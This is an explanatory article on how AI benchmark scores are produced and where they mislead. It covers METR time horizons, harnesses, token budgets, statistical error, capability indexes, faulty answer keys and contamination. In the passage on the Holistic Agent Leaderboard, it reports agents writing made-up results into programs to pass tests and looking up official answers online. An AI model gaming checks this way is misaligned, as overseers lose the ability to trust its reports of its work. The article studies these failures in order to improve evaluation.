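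The fall to 7 hours 11 minutes comes almost entirely from leaving out the five RE-Bench problems, all of which are public. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on several of them, including one where it succeeded on every attempt and its predecessor on none. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that the fall just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%.

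Nearly all these alternatives stay within METR's published ranges, as METR points out, but mostly because those ranges are so wide. Nearly all of them also lower the 50% horizons of recent models. The version with a single slope for all models was the best of the methods in METR's note at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. In a separate comparison, Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. "Eight to twelve hours" would have been a fairer summary of Opus 4.6's horizon than "twelve hours".

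### Is human time a sound measure of difficulty?

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. In its note, METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. A task can take a person hours because it involves a lot of typing, which an agent does in seconds. Another can take a person two minutes but depend on something models are bad at.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's data. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then compared it with the time humans need. The two correlate well across the whole suite, but the relationship nearly disappears among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes.

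Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal progress. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a curve that allows for the flat stretch, and the curve predicted results on unseen tasks better. The estimates changed most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's published ranges.

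They also calculated each model's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. This supports using the chart to compare which models are better and by how much. The time labels on its axis are less well supported, at least at the low end, where "four minutes" and "15 minutes" describe models of fairly similar ability. The old suite can't show whether human time tracks difficulty among tasks of a week or more, since none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours.

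Outside software, the time a task takes humans may be a bad measure of how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video-understanding tasks, where human time had little relation to whether models succeeded. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more basic objection: the exponential growth may come from the scale used to measure it. If models' total score on METR's tasks rises by the same number of points every few months, and each further group of tasks takes people several times as long as the one before, the horizon will multiply each time and the chart will show exponential growth. The essay adds that if ability were proportional to the horizon,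 Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, because the horizon had reached about five hours by then and rose by about seven more with Opus 4.6.

The objection is a good reason not to read the chart as showing that AI gets twice as intelligent every few months. It is much weaker against the practical claim about how long a task AI can complete. An employer who wants to know whether an agent can complete a well-specified programming job that takes a person a day can use a measurement in human time, whatever the right scale for intelligence may be.

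### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Such an employer should worry more that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Each one is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Most jobs involve other people, incomplete requirements and results that no program can judge. METR accepts this criticism and has published evidence for it. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

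In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside two AI companies to argue that models' time horizons are far shorter on real work than METR's chart implies. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. The comparison doesn't test METR's own measurements directly, because Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's general index of model ability into METR-style horizons. But the conversion method is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 30, and much of the gap probably comes from the difference between tidy tasks and ordinary ones.

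METR has responded by broadening the test. The November update includes a few tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on these than on tasks a program can check.

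## Why do two evaluators report different scores for the same model?

METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from about 7 to 12 hours, depending on how staff fitted the curve and which tasks they counted. Scores on ordinary benchmarks depend on similar choices, most of which evaluators make before testing begins.

The ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is unusual for GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI compared its GPQA results with developers' published scores for a selection of leading models, it found no statistically significant differences. But GPQA Diamond is a very simple benchmark, since the model only has to read a question and pick one of four answers. Tests of agents involve many more settings, and the gaps can be much larger.

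### Prompt and harness

GPQA Diamond has no standard prompt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs for running it, each with differently worded instructions. Two of the prompts include an instruction to think step by step. The programs' default temperatures, which control how random the model's output is, range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and got scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance alone can produce that spread, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

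The harness usually matters more. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's scores under the two official harnesses differed by 37 points.

Two honest evaluators can publish very different scores for the same model because the choice between a standard and a customised harness depends on their aims. Guidance from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends always scoring every model's answers by the same rules, but is more flexible about prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt them to the model, because a poorly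 suited prompt reveals little about its ability. Someone comparing models has more reason to keep them fixed.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton-led group (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) set out to separate the effects of the model, the harness and the benchmark on scores. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the study's nine benchmarks had ever been run with the same harness on four or more of its nine models.

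The models were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The benchmarks covered four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Using and searching the web | Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench, GAIA |
| Scientific research | CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench, SciCode |
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO |
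| Customer service | τ-bench's airline tasks |

The group made 21,730 runs on these benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Its software spread the work over hundreds of rented computers, which cut the time from weeks to hours.

No harness was best for every model. On Online Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct, so a test with only one harness would have favoured one company. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577 and scored within two percentage points of it.

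The group also built a general-purpose harness and compared it with harnesses designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised harness scored higher in nine of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Even with a specialised harness, a model can score lower than it does with another one. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a website by Princeton's SAgE team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher on CORE-Bench with a harness based on Claude Code than with the team's original one. Much of the benchmark's difficulty had therefore come from the harness. After correcting a few grading errors by hand, the team declared the benchmark solved.

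To find out why agents failed, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, but they mean some low scores partly measure faulty software. On two of the benchmarks, the agent's final answer also broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks.

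Some instructions also affected scores. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it could not confirm that the information was sufficient. In other cases, the benchmark's instructions required a blank answer when the agent had found nothing, but the harness required an answer in a different form. Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the explanation counted as a wrong answer.

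The transcripts also contained errors that would have inflated scores. A harness in τ-bench's official code gave the agent worked examples taken from the test. The group discovered this only after paying for the runs, and threw those results out. In eight AssistantBench cases the agent found the official answer online, and in other tasks agents wrote plausible but made-up results into their programs to pass the tests. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which an accuracy score treats like any other failure.

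The website now has 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to which agent is best today. Its findings about harnesses have held up better, as the ARC-AGI-3 results from late 2026 show.

### Reasoning effort and token budgets

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Kapoor and colleagues compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, more reasoning brought no improvement or made the score worse. But "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning for the Anthropic models, so this result is weak evidence about much larger budgets.

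In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with budgets of millions of tokens. They used one simple harness, which summarised older material when the record grew too long. They ran every task ten times per model and let the model submit up to 999 answers in each run. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right.

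They then compared scores at the budget typical of published tests with those at their own, much larger limit. The last column shows the average gain across the six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
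| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models, so it is only a rough estimate. Still, most of the newer models kept improving well beyond one million tokens, Epoch AI's usual limit.

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small mainly because their usual token limits are already generous. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower limit and finds that going from one million to ten million tokens raised programming scores by about 25%. HealthBench was the only benchmark on which every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and a medical conversation offers no such check.

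Time limits have a similar effect. Terminal-Bench limits working time, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate how many tokens models used before the time ran out. They estimated 7.3 million tokens at the longest published limit, about 3.3 hours. If two evaluators set the same time limit but one has a faster connection to the model, that evaluator's agent can do more work.

Token budgets matter a great deal in cybersecurity. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best current models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

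UK AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for its standard time horizons even though it knows the limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often on these tasks that nobody can calculate a horizon. The limit also makes successive models comparable, but only partly. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the trend in cyber horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator with a small token budget would conclude that progress was much slower.

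*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, focuses more on the limits of this effect. In every period it examined, scores eventually stopped rising as models used more tokens. Models trained with more computing power also scored higher at every token budget, so extra tokens can't fully replace a better model.

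Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons a model's token use may rise. The model may be using more tokens on the same task, or it may be completing longer tasks that would also have cost more if a person had done them. AISI's data suggest that longer tasks account for part of the rise, since the tokens an agent needs increase with the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first.

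McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve that shows the score at each budget. This seems right for a safety test, which is meant to show what a well-funded attacker could achieve. A company choosing a model for everyday work mainly needs the score at the budget it intends to pay for.

### Number of attempts

Repeated attempts raise scores even when the budget for each attempt stays the same. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in each of two runs. Its score was 17% when Epoch AI counted every problem it solved in either run.

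In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, allowing further submissions within a run raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the harness revealed whether each answer was right, compared with 9 when it gave no feedback.

In these scores, a task counts as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Like pass@k, this is reasonable only where someone can recognise a correct answer. For example, an attacker can tell when they have broken into a computer.

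### API provider and benchmark version

An evaluator testing an open-weight model has to choose among many companies that provide access to it. When Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond, every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers off before the advertised limit or returned nothing. One provider never received the reasoning setting, so the model performed the same on low, medium and high.

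In this experiment, Epoch AI counted such errors as wrong answers to show their effect. Normally it repeats failed requests until they work, and Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times. Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6, a newer model, than with Qwen3, an established one, and evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test new models.

How the harness calls a model can affect its score, even with the same provider. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own type of API and a common standard one. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace a model without notice with a different version under the same name. A later evaluator may then be unable to reproduce a correct score.

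The same benchmark name can also refer to different sets of tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on 2.1. Less visibly, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because it had trouble setting up the rest. "Humanity's Last Exam" can mean any of three question sets whose scores are not comparable: the 2,500 public questions, the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond that Artificial Analysis uses, or the 100 questions that McFadyen and colleagues chose after removing the multiple-choice ones.

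### What evaluations cost

Testing one agent for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest benchmark, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, the most expensive. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. Tests of newer models can routinely cost about that much, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs did. The limits for FrontierMath Erdős allow spending of up to $20,400 per model.

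Large token budgets are expensive. UK AISI's set of 71 short cyber tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run, could use 17.75 billion tokens for one model. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $17,750, compared with less than $900 at the 2.5-million limit. UK AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised success on cyber tasks by about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

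A government institute or a developer can afford to test many models, but a university group usually has to choose which to test. Kapoor and colleagues had money from philanthropic funders and Princeton, and free use of OpenAI's models. OpenRouter, which connects users to many providers, paid for the tests Epoch AI ran on its platform. The International Network calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

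Cheaper testing is often good enough for choosing a model. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost. The most expensive model was among those offering the best accuracy for their price on only one of the nine benchmarks. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% after its release, so a cost recorded at launch may soon be out of date.

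### When a difference is only chance

Suppose one model solves 36 of the 41 private problems in the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 and another solves 34. Their scores are 88% and 83%. If the problems are a sample from all the similar problems that Epoch AI could have used, a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a share *p* of *n* problems it is

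$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 5.1 points for the first model and 5.9 for the second. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score, so the first model's interval runs from roughly 78% to 98%, which easily includes the second model's score.

An evaluator can estimate the error on the gap by squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the square root. That error is 7.8 points, larger than the 4.9-point gap, so these results give no good reason to think that the first model is better.

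That calculation treats the two results as unrelated, but both models attempted the same problems. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the problems on which the models differ. If the first model solved everything the second did and two more, the standard error of the gap drops to 3.4 points. If the first solved five problems that the second missed, and the second solved three that the first missed, the gap is the same but the standard error is 6.9 points. An evaluator therefore needs each model's result on every problem, which many published leaderboards don't include.

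A two-problem lead isn't convincing evidence that one model is better, even if the models' results differ on only those two problems. If the models are equally good, each difference is equally likely to favour either one, so two differences would favour the same model half the time. Five would all favour the same model about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, a single run of 41 problems therefore can't separate two models unless one leads by at least six problems, or about 15 points.

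In Epoch AI's October 2025 evaluation, GPT-5 Pro came first on the original Tier 4, solving six of 48 problems, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI noted that the lead was not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro also solved six problems in a second run, through the API, but only four of them were the same as in the first run.

Running the same problems again reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of problems, which takes four times as many problems to halve.

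Related questions make the real error larger than the formula suggests. If a test has 40 questions in eight groups of five, and a model that can answer one question in a group can answer them all, the test has only eight independent results. At a score of 80%, the formula gives a standard error of 6.3 points for 40 separate questions, but the true figure is 14.1. METR gives similar tasks less weight for this reason.

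NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of questions like them. The worked case above concerns generalised accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy, so a report should state which one it means.

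NIST also recommends considering a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and got narrower error ranges than with simple averages, but the method required more assumptions. The method can also detect differences in consistency when average scores are equal. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or wrong, while their results on the fallacy questions varied more between tries.

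NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a broader, voluntary draft guide in January 2026. Under the draft, evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measures, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (2026). In its comments on the draft, Princeton's SAgE team argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a main objective.

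### How many benchmarks become one number

Combining benchmarks can reduce the effect of chance on any one of them, but each model has usually been tested on a different set. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles this with item response theory, a method used in school examinations to compare students who took different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model *m* an ability *C_m* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D_b* and a slope *α_b*. The model's expected score is

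$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

METR fits the same kind of curve to task lengths. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
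|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with an ECI. The old and corrected versions of FrontierMath appear as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty, so correcting the test doesn't make models seem to improve suddenly.

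The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports every other model's value relative to those two, with a 90% range. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near either end are poor measures of ability. For example, in the simplified version of the index in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% implies 176, give or take 4. As models saturate the hard benchmarks, their ECI becomes less certain. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

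The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a plain weighted average. Version 5.0.1 gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories.

| Category | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

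Ten more points on Terminal-Bench-Science add 1.5 points to the index, while ten more on AutomationBench add only 0.5. These weights are judgements about what matters, and a company that wants an agent to handle its invoices might reasonably reverse them.

AA-Briefcase, which consists of long business projects, produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Elo is a scale from chess that converts wins and losses between pairs of competitors into points. To include this rating in its index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, which becomes 25%. Every additional 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index.

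Artificial Analysis's average is easier to understand than the ECI, and the company runs the tests itself under similar conditions. The ECI can use many more benchmarks and compare models tested on different ones, but it is affected by any differences in harness and budget among the scores that Epoch AI collects from others.

### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

A one-degree rise on a thermometer is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) questions METR's time-based scale and argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% may be most of what matters for an autopilot, while for scientific discovery the first few successes may matter more than any later improvement.

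The ECI doesn't remove the problem, because its formula assumes how much ability a given rise in score represents. It treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%, on every benchmark with the same slope. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, started from the simpler assumption that scores rise roughly in proportion to ability until they approach 0% or 100%.

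Lewis concedes that changing the curve would mostly alter small gaps between models, without changing the overall picture. A more serious worry is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If each new generation of tests covers a wider or narrower range of ability than the last, the index can show steady progress when real progress is speeding up or slowing down. The formula can correct for this only if its curve has the right shape for every benchmark.

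This objection does little to undermine the ranking of the models, because a model that scores higher on most of 59 benchmarks is very probably more capable in general. It does matter for claims about the size and speed of progress. METR's time horizons rise exponentially while the ECI's rise is closer to linear, and Lewis regards the two charts as showing essentially the same trend on different scales. Both show progress accelerating in 2024, but a change in the kinds of tests people were building could have produced that pattern in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

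## How often are the test questions faulty or already known to the model?

Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's indexes depend on their underlying benchmarks to mark correct answers as correct. Audits of well-known benchmarks have found faults in between about 1% and more than 40% of the questions. Wrong answer keys make good models look worse than they are, while contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, makes them look better.

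### The correction of FrontierMath

Early human reviews of FrontierMath suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three problems that Epoch repaired in January 2026. One had a faulty grader that had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other two had mistakes in their wording. Several models had correctly solved one of these, a public sample problem, as it was written, but received no credit because the official answer was for the problem its author had meant to ask.

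Epoch AI then used AI to review the whole benchmark. On 11 May, it announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were correct. It released the corrected version on 12 June, after people had checked the flags.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
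| Remaining | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Every problem had passed review by a second mathematician. But a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who doesn't solve the problem independently can easily miss a small error that changes the answer.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar. Some of the increases were large. GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to between 72% and 75% on the new one, depending on the source. Google's AI co-mathematician, which had run without the usual computing limits on the old version, went from 48% to about 76%.

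By a rough calculation, the corrections account for most of GPT-5.5's rise. Its old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. If it failed all the faulty ones, it solved 17 of about 29 sound problems, or 59%. At the same rate on the repaired problems, it would have scored 59% on the new version. It actually solved about six more problems than that, which the corrections don't explain. The same calculation predicts 79% for the co-mathematician, slightly more than it scored.

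Changed settings probably don't explain the rest. Epoch AI gives models the same prompt and the same limit of one million tokens in both versions. It raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, months before GPT-5.5 came out. The repaired problems may have been easier than average, or GPT-5.5 may have scored well by chance.

The errors also cast doubt on Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Because 42% of the problems had errors, some of the ten that GPT-5 kept failing may have been impossible to get right. Faulty problems probably explain part of the limit that Epoch AI measured.

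### Wrong answers in general exams

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, used human experts and an AI agent that searches the research literature to check 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the questions, give or take 4 percentage points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and chemists expect it to be a solid.

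FutureHouse blamed two of the exam's rules for the errors. Leading models had to fail each question, and reviewers could skip fully verifying an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers had experts review the disputed subjects again, estimated an error rate of about 18%, and promised a regularly updated version. The two estimates differ partly because specialists disagree about what counts as an error. Even the lower estimate is high for an exam on which the top models' scores are only a few points apart.

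*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later attempt to clean the whole exam, certified 1,811 of the 2,500 questions, many after revision, and set aside the other 689 as uncertain. Models scored roughly 7 to 10 points higher on the cleaned version.

Older exams have errors too. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to virology. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a comparison of 12 models' answers to 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They found that 63 of the 69 disputed questions had wrong answer keys, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was correct. The wrong keys affect only about 1% of the questions compared, but this method can't find errors that the models make too.

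The grader can also be wrong when the answer key is right. Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, came with its own judging model, Omni-Judge. Experts examined the cases where Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini disagreed and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of them. Harder problems need a more capable judge, because a weaker one's mistakes will hide real differences between models.

### Tests that reject working code

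SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent bug reports and checks its fixes with hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks, and discarded about two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other faults. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest.

In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they judged that 59.4% had tests that rejected working solutions. About a third of the 138 had tests that demanded one particular implementation, such as a function with a name that the bug report never mentioned. Roughly another fifth had tests for features that the report had not requested.

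The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored above 93%, so it must have passed many of the tests that OpenAI considered unfair. This does not prove that Mythos had memorised the solutions, because a strong model may write the particular implementation a test requires by following the project's usual style.

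OpenAI also found direct signs of contamination. For some tasks GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original human fix or details of the task that they had not been given. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. Anthropic instead screened for tasks that Mythos seemed to have memorised, and reported that Mythos kept its lead over the previous model with those tasks left out. That is fairly good evidence of real improvement, although such a screen only catches memorisation that leaves visible traces.

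LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, has similar trouble to SWE-bench Verified. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor describes frequent problems with wrong or insufficient test cases. Insufficient tests inflate scores because they pass programs that fail on untested inputs.

### Points for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks for two kinds of fault. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can complete a task without the skill it is meant to test, or can't complete it even with that skill. It lacks outcome validity if the checker's result doesn't match what the agent achieved. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, and seven had faults in outcome validity.

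Many of τ-bench's airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request and change nothing, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on that set, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, an AI judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63 minutes.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse, in relative terms. In the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on their findings, they ask benchmark developers to show that each task is solvable and to publish the scores of trivial agents, among other things. Publishing these scores takes little work and is very useful, because a reader who knows that an idle agent gets 38% can tell that 45% is not impressive. When the team applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it reduced the overestimate of agents'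 performance by 33%.

### Has the model seen the test before?

People post benchmark questions, solutions and discussions on the public web, much of which developers use to train models. This contamination is a matter of degree, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a lecture cited in Epoch AI's paper on the Erdős problems. At one extreme, a model repeats a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it combines published results in a new way, which is legitimate research. Even with open problems, it can be hard to judge where a solution lies between the two.

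Researchers have three main ways of detecting contamination. One is to compare models' results on old questions with their results on new ones of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM8K, a popular public problem set, and on about 1,000 new problems written to match it. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

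A similar comparison for SWE-bench Verified gave a more worrying result. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the bug report, and none of the project's code, and asked which file contained the bug. Models were right in up to 76% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, but in at most 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Some of the gap may come from general knowledge of famous projects, which is also useful in real work, rather than memory of the test questions.

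The second method is to alter the questions. If a model can work out the price of seven apples but fails when the number changes to nine, it has probably memorised the answer. Apple researchers did this to GSM8K in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), and the scores of the models they tested fell when only the numbers changed. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which weakens this evidence of memorisation.

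The third is to check whether the model can recall the text itself, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Some authors make this easier by putting a long random string, called a canary, in their files. A model that can complete the string has almost certainly seen the file or a copy of it. Recall doesn't show how much seeing the text raised the model's score, and a model may benefit from having seen a solution it can't recite.

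FrontierMath allows a rare direct test, because OpenAI has seen some of the answers and not others. For the original version OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. It had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two groups:

| | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions held back |
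|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and the two differences point in opposite directions. A very large advantage from OpenAI's access should have appeared in both rows. But with only 53 held-back solutions in Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the ten-point gap there is about 7.5 points, so the comparison could miss a moderate advantage. Anthropic had no such access, yet its Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version in June 2026, which is better evidence that FrontierMath scores reflect ability.

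### The price of secrecy

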